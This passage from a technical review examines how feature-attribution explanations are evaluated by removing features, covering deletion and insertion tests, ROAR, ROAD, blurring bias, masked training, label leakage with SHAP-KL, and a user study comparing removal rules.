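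This is limited reassurance because the order of the methods can stay the same while the order of the tokens within an explanation changes, and both models are much smaller and older than today's leading models. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, attention masking and mask tokens, which reduces the influence of any one rule but hides cases where the rules disagree. For a newer model, an analyst can explain a few dozen answers with two removal rules and compare the highest-scoring passages.

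## Testing explanations by removing features

Nobody knows the correct feature scores for a large model, so an analyst usually can't check two explanations of the same prediction against them. The most common tests instead remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls. Such a test needs its own rule for removing features, and the choice of rule can change which explanation does better.

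### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test has four steps.

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Remove the top feature, run the model on the rebuilt input and record the output.
3. Remove the next feature as well, and continue until none is left.
4. Plot the output against the share of features removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area means the output fell early, which suggests a better explanation. For images, researchers often call this test pixel-flipping, as in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025). The insertion test starts with all features removed and restores them in the same order, so a large area is better. Some researchers also run the deletion test in reverse, removing the lowest-ranked features first, in which case the output should fall slowly.

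Deletion and insertion can lead to different conclusions about which ranking is better. Suppose a model returns 1 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present and 0 otherwise, and does not use feature 3. The rankings 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 do equally well on insertion, because restoring feature 1 brings the output back to 1. The ranking 1, 2, 3 does better on deletion, because the output reaches 0 after two removals instead of three.

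Both tests use only the order of the features, so an explanation that gives two features scores of 0.50 and 0.49 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.98 and 0.01. Jethani and colleagues point out that sometimes no single order is best for every number of features. If features 1 and 2 predict the label perfectly together but poorly apart, and feature 3 alone predicts it almost perfectly, then the best single feature is 3 but the best pair is 1 and 2, so a ranking that puts the best single feature first can't have the best pair in its top two places.

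### Two baselines that pick different winners

A hypothetical model computes a health risk score as 0.01 × age + 0.05 × cigarettes per day. A patient aged 50 who smokes six cigarettes a day scores 0.80. The average person in the data is 45 and smokes two a day.

Explanation A uses a baseline of zeros and gives age 0.50 and cigarettes 0.30. Explanation B uses the averages as its baseline and gives age 0.05 and cigarettes 0.20. The deletion test therefore removes age first for A and cigarettes first for B. The table gives the test results for both, with the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1.

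| Values the test inserts | Explanation | Output after 0, 1 and 2 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A | 0.80, 0.30, 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Zeros | B | 0.80, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Averages | A | 0.80, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Averages | B | 0.80, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.64 |

Each explanation outperforms the others when the test uses that explanation's baseline. As in the Lending Club ranking experiment, this is certain for a linear model (barring ties), because removing a feature lowers the output by exactly that feature's attribution.

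Running the test with several removal rules reveals the reversal but does not settle whether A or B is better. The mean raw area is 0.53 for A and 0.54 for B, so A does slightly better. But replacing features with zeros produces a total drop of 0.80, while replacing them with averages produces a drop of only 0.25, so the zeros have much more influence on the comparison. If the analyst rescales each curve to run from 1 to 0, the mean area is 0.54 for A and 0.46 for B, so B does better. The test still evaluates the original model, which is an advantage over some of the remedies below, but the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each rule.

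With photographs, the output can also fall because the filled image is unlike the images the model was trained on, which is the missingness bias described earlier. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) ran the deletion test on six attribution methods, using both zeros and random noise as fills. It concludes that losing information and leaving isolated pixels, which are unfamiliar to the model, both contribute to the decline.

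### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. (They are a different group from Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, who studied permutation.) A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the mean colour. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged photographs still contained most of the information, but the original network could not use it.

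ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) tests an attribution method by using it to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replacing the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean colour, and training a network from scratch on the result. Lower accuracy is taken to mean that the explanation is better. The researchers built 540 modified datasets this way from three image collections and trained five networks on each.

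Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (another gradient method) did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of an explanation, did far better than random.

ROAR evaluates new networks that share the original's architecture, so *GANMEX* (2020) describes it as closer to a test of which features matter in the dataset. Suppose two symptoms always occur together and the original model uses only symptom 1. An explanation that attributes the model's predictions only to symptom 1 is correct. But if ROAR removes symptom 1 from every record, the new model learns to use symptom 2 and loses no accuracy, so the explanation scores poorly. Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy, and they measure accuracy at several levels of removal to find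 the point where the last redundant feature is removed.

Their own check of ROAR illustrates the same problem. They simulated 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and ranked those four last. Removing the other twelve quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy when the model was not retrained, but with retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone. They present this as a success because it correctly shows that the ranking was bad.

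However, all 16 features shared a source of noise. A linear model can use an uninformative feature to subtract noise from an informative one, as in x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The original model therefore probably did rely on the twelve uninformative features. ROAR correctly showed which features carried information, but that doesn't establish which ones the model used.

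Retraining is in effect another removal rule, because the new network predicts the label from the remaining features, much like the separate models trained on labels described earlier. ROAR should therefore tend to favour explanations that measure the features' information about the label over explanations that measure how the original model uses its inputs.

### When the gap itself gives the answer

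Retraining also lets the new network learn from the location of the gaps, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and removing it leaves a gap on the same side. The new network can infer the object's side from the gap, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

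Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources of information:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask, x′ is the image after filling, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The last term cancels some of the second, but it is zero if the mask can be recovered from the filled image, as happens when every removed pixel has the same colour.

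To test how much information masks contain, the researchers trained a network only on masks of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, not on their pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

Rong and colleagues fill in removed pixels so that the gaps are hard for a network to detect. They set each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves for all their values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averaging. They ranked eight attribution methods using this fill and using a fixed colour, and measured how well different versions of the test agreed.

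| Versions of the test compared | Rank correlation, fixed colour | Rank correlation, noisy average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest-ranked first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest-ranked first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

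When removed pixels were filled with the fixed colour, the methods that scored well depended on the order of removal. When they were filled with the noisy average, retraining made little difference to the rankings, so the researchers dropped the retraining step and called the new test ROAD (RemOve And Debias). Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

ROAD evaluates the original network, which removes the main objection to ROAR. But the table measures agreement between tests, and tests can agree on a wrong ranking. As with inpainting, the fill barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so that pixel gets little credit even if the network uses it. The fill also can't be applied to tabular data, because columns have no neighbours to average.

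### Blurring an explanation improves its score

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a flaw in both tests, ROAR and ROAD. They blurred the attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring can't add information about the model, because the filter uses only the map. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81, across three image datasets and nine kinds of map.

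Blurring an explanation gathers its highest-ranked pixels into solid patches, and removing solid patches destroys more of a picture than removing the same number of scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left retrained networks with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left them with 28%, even though neither choice depended on the model.

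This bias may partly explain the original ROAR result, since SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels. Song and colleagues found that smoothness alone predicted most of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods. They recommend reporting a measure of smoothness with the score. They did not test text or tables, where the bias may differ.

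### Training the model on masked inputs

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal reject the usual reason for retraining. They argue that if a fixed model's output falls when an analyst replaces some features, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the fall. Retraining the model to make the altered inputs familiar would, on their view, produce a different model.

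Their own objection is close to the extrapolation argument described earlier. If someone trains BERT to classify single words and then replaces a word with the mask token, the output, and therefore every score, depends on the initial weights, the random seed and other settings, because the token never occurred in the training examples.

They therefore added a masked copy of every example to each training batch, keeping the label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average across six text datasets. They also compared five removal rules on ordinary models. Some rules produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but masked training helped much more than choosing a better rule.

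This approach evaluates the same model that makes the predictions, one prediction at a time, which ROAR can't do. Like the masked training described earlier, however, it can't test an existing model without retraining it. Apart from the complete examples, the training masks keep at most half the words, while the deletion version of the test keeps up to 95%.

### Explanations that leak the label

Jethani and colleagues also train on masked inputs, but they train a separate evaluation model, which learns to predict the label from randomly masked inputs. They use this model to compare all the explanations. For each explanation, they increase the share of top-ranked features they keep from 0% to 100% and plot the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the evaluation model assigns to the true label. A larger area under this inclusion curve is better.

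Random masks stop the evaluation model from learning that a gap in a certain place means a certain class, but an explanation can still reveal the label through its choice of features. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and two independent tests each give the right result 70% of the time. For a patient with one positive and one negative test, the results cancel and the probability of disease is 0.5.

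When a patient has one positive and one negative test, an explanation of the class "disease" ranks the positive test first. If the analyst keeps only that test, the evaluation model returns 0.7 for disease. An explanation of the class "healthy" ranks the negative test first, and keeping only that test returns 0.7 for healthy. So if the analyst always explains the true label, that label gets a probability of 0.7 with one test but only 0.5 with both. The evaluation model's probabilities assume that the remaining test was chosen at random, but the explanation ranked it first because it agreed with the label. Over all patients, the average log-likelihood is −0.43 with one test and −0.54 with both.

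Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage, and prove that it can't happen on average if the explanation doesn't depend on the true label. They propose SHAP-KL, a version of SHAP that scores a set of features by how closely the predicted probabilities of all classes match those from the full input. For the patient with conflicting tests, keeping either test alone moves the probabilities away from 50:50, so agreeing with the label doesn't raise a test's score.

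One study compared ten explanation methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. When explaining the true label, many of the usual methods, which explain one class at a time, scored higher with some of the features than with all of them. SHAP-KL and a faster version of it, which cannot leak information about the label, generally did not. Some of the excess could come from error in the evaluation model, which may handle small sets of features better, but the excess was smaller for these two methods.

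When the usual methods explained the predicted class instead, the advantage of the new methods was less clear. The new methods had higher average scores on the heart recordings and the retinal photographs but lower ones on the discharge notes, where LIME tied for the best score. Changing only how SHAP removed features made little difference. Ordinary SHAP and SHAP-S, a version that uses a surrogate model, had overlapping confidence intervals on all three datasets.

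Hase, Xie and Bansal object that a separate evaluation model may not reflect what the original model does. Jethani and colleagues checked that their evaluation model was as accurate as the original on complete inputs. This check supports the evaluation model's quality, but two equally accurate models can rely on different features.

### Whether test scores predict usefulness

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that an explanation helps anyone. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the 2026 audit of eight removal rules mentioned earlier, measured both test scores and whether explanations helped people. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets covering maternal health, income, two kinds of credit, and card fraud. The predictions came from either a logistic regression or an ensemble of decision trees.

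For each case, a participant saw the model's risk score and the patient's or customer's data. Most cases came with a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short written reasons based on them, while a control group of cases had no explanation. The participant then marked the case as a risk or not, stated how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

The deletion and insertion columns below are averages over datasets and models. This deletion test measures how quickly the prediction becomes uncertain, and lower scores are better. The last three columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the average explanation (for clarity) or from no explanation (for confidence and accuracy).

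| Removal rule | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform draws | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Each column drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
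| Nearby inputs with a different prediction | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Records with chosen model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The zero baseline did best on the deletion test but received the worst clarity ratings, and the rule that did best on the insertion test received the second-worst clarity ratings. In a case-by-case analysis that adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience, no standard test score was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

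Conditional removal raised confidence the most but did not improve accuracy. According to the audit, this is a warning that explanations can lead people to rely on a model too much. But the accuracy figures are imprecise. For the rule with the highest accuracy, the reported error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so the study could have missed a useful improvement or a modest harm.

Another reason for caution about the comparison between rules is that participants judged less accurate scores for two of them. To keep the conditions equal, the researchers trained neural networks to produce the scores for every rule, with the same computing budget. The network's top feature matched the top feature from a careful Kernel SHAP calculation 90% of the time for the zero baseline, but only 63% for conditional removal and 53% for nearby inputs with a different prediction. The audit also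 doesn't state which values its deletion test inserts. If it inserts zeros, the zero baseline had the same advantage as explanation A in the smoking example.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To compare removal rules alone, a researcher would have to use the same trained model, output, cases, feature groups, class being explained and method of summarising the effects for every rule.

The estimates should also be about equally accurate. The audit shows that an equal computing budget doesn't guarantee this, since some rules are harder to estimate. It would be better to keep sampling until each rule's error falls below the same limit, or at least to report the error next to the result.

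The removal rule used in the test needs the most care. Researchers can test every explanation under every removal rule and report all the results, as the smoking table does for two baselines. Good results only when the test uses the explanation's own rule are very weak evidence for that rule, while good results under the other rules as well are stronger evidence. For images, the comparison should include random masks with the same area and smoothness as the explanation's mask, so that an explanation doesn't score well just for removing a solid patch.

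In a study with people, participants also need to know the reference for the scores, such as all applicants or only the approved ones.

When a model's formula is known, a researcher can partly test an explanation by checking whether it gives a score of zero to features the model never uses. But a nonzero score for such a feature is an error only if the explanation is meant to show how the model uses its inputs, so the researcher has to decide whether that is the aim before running the test.
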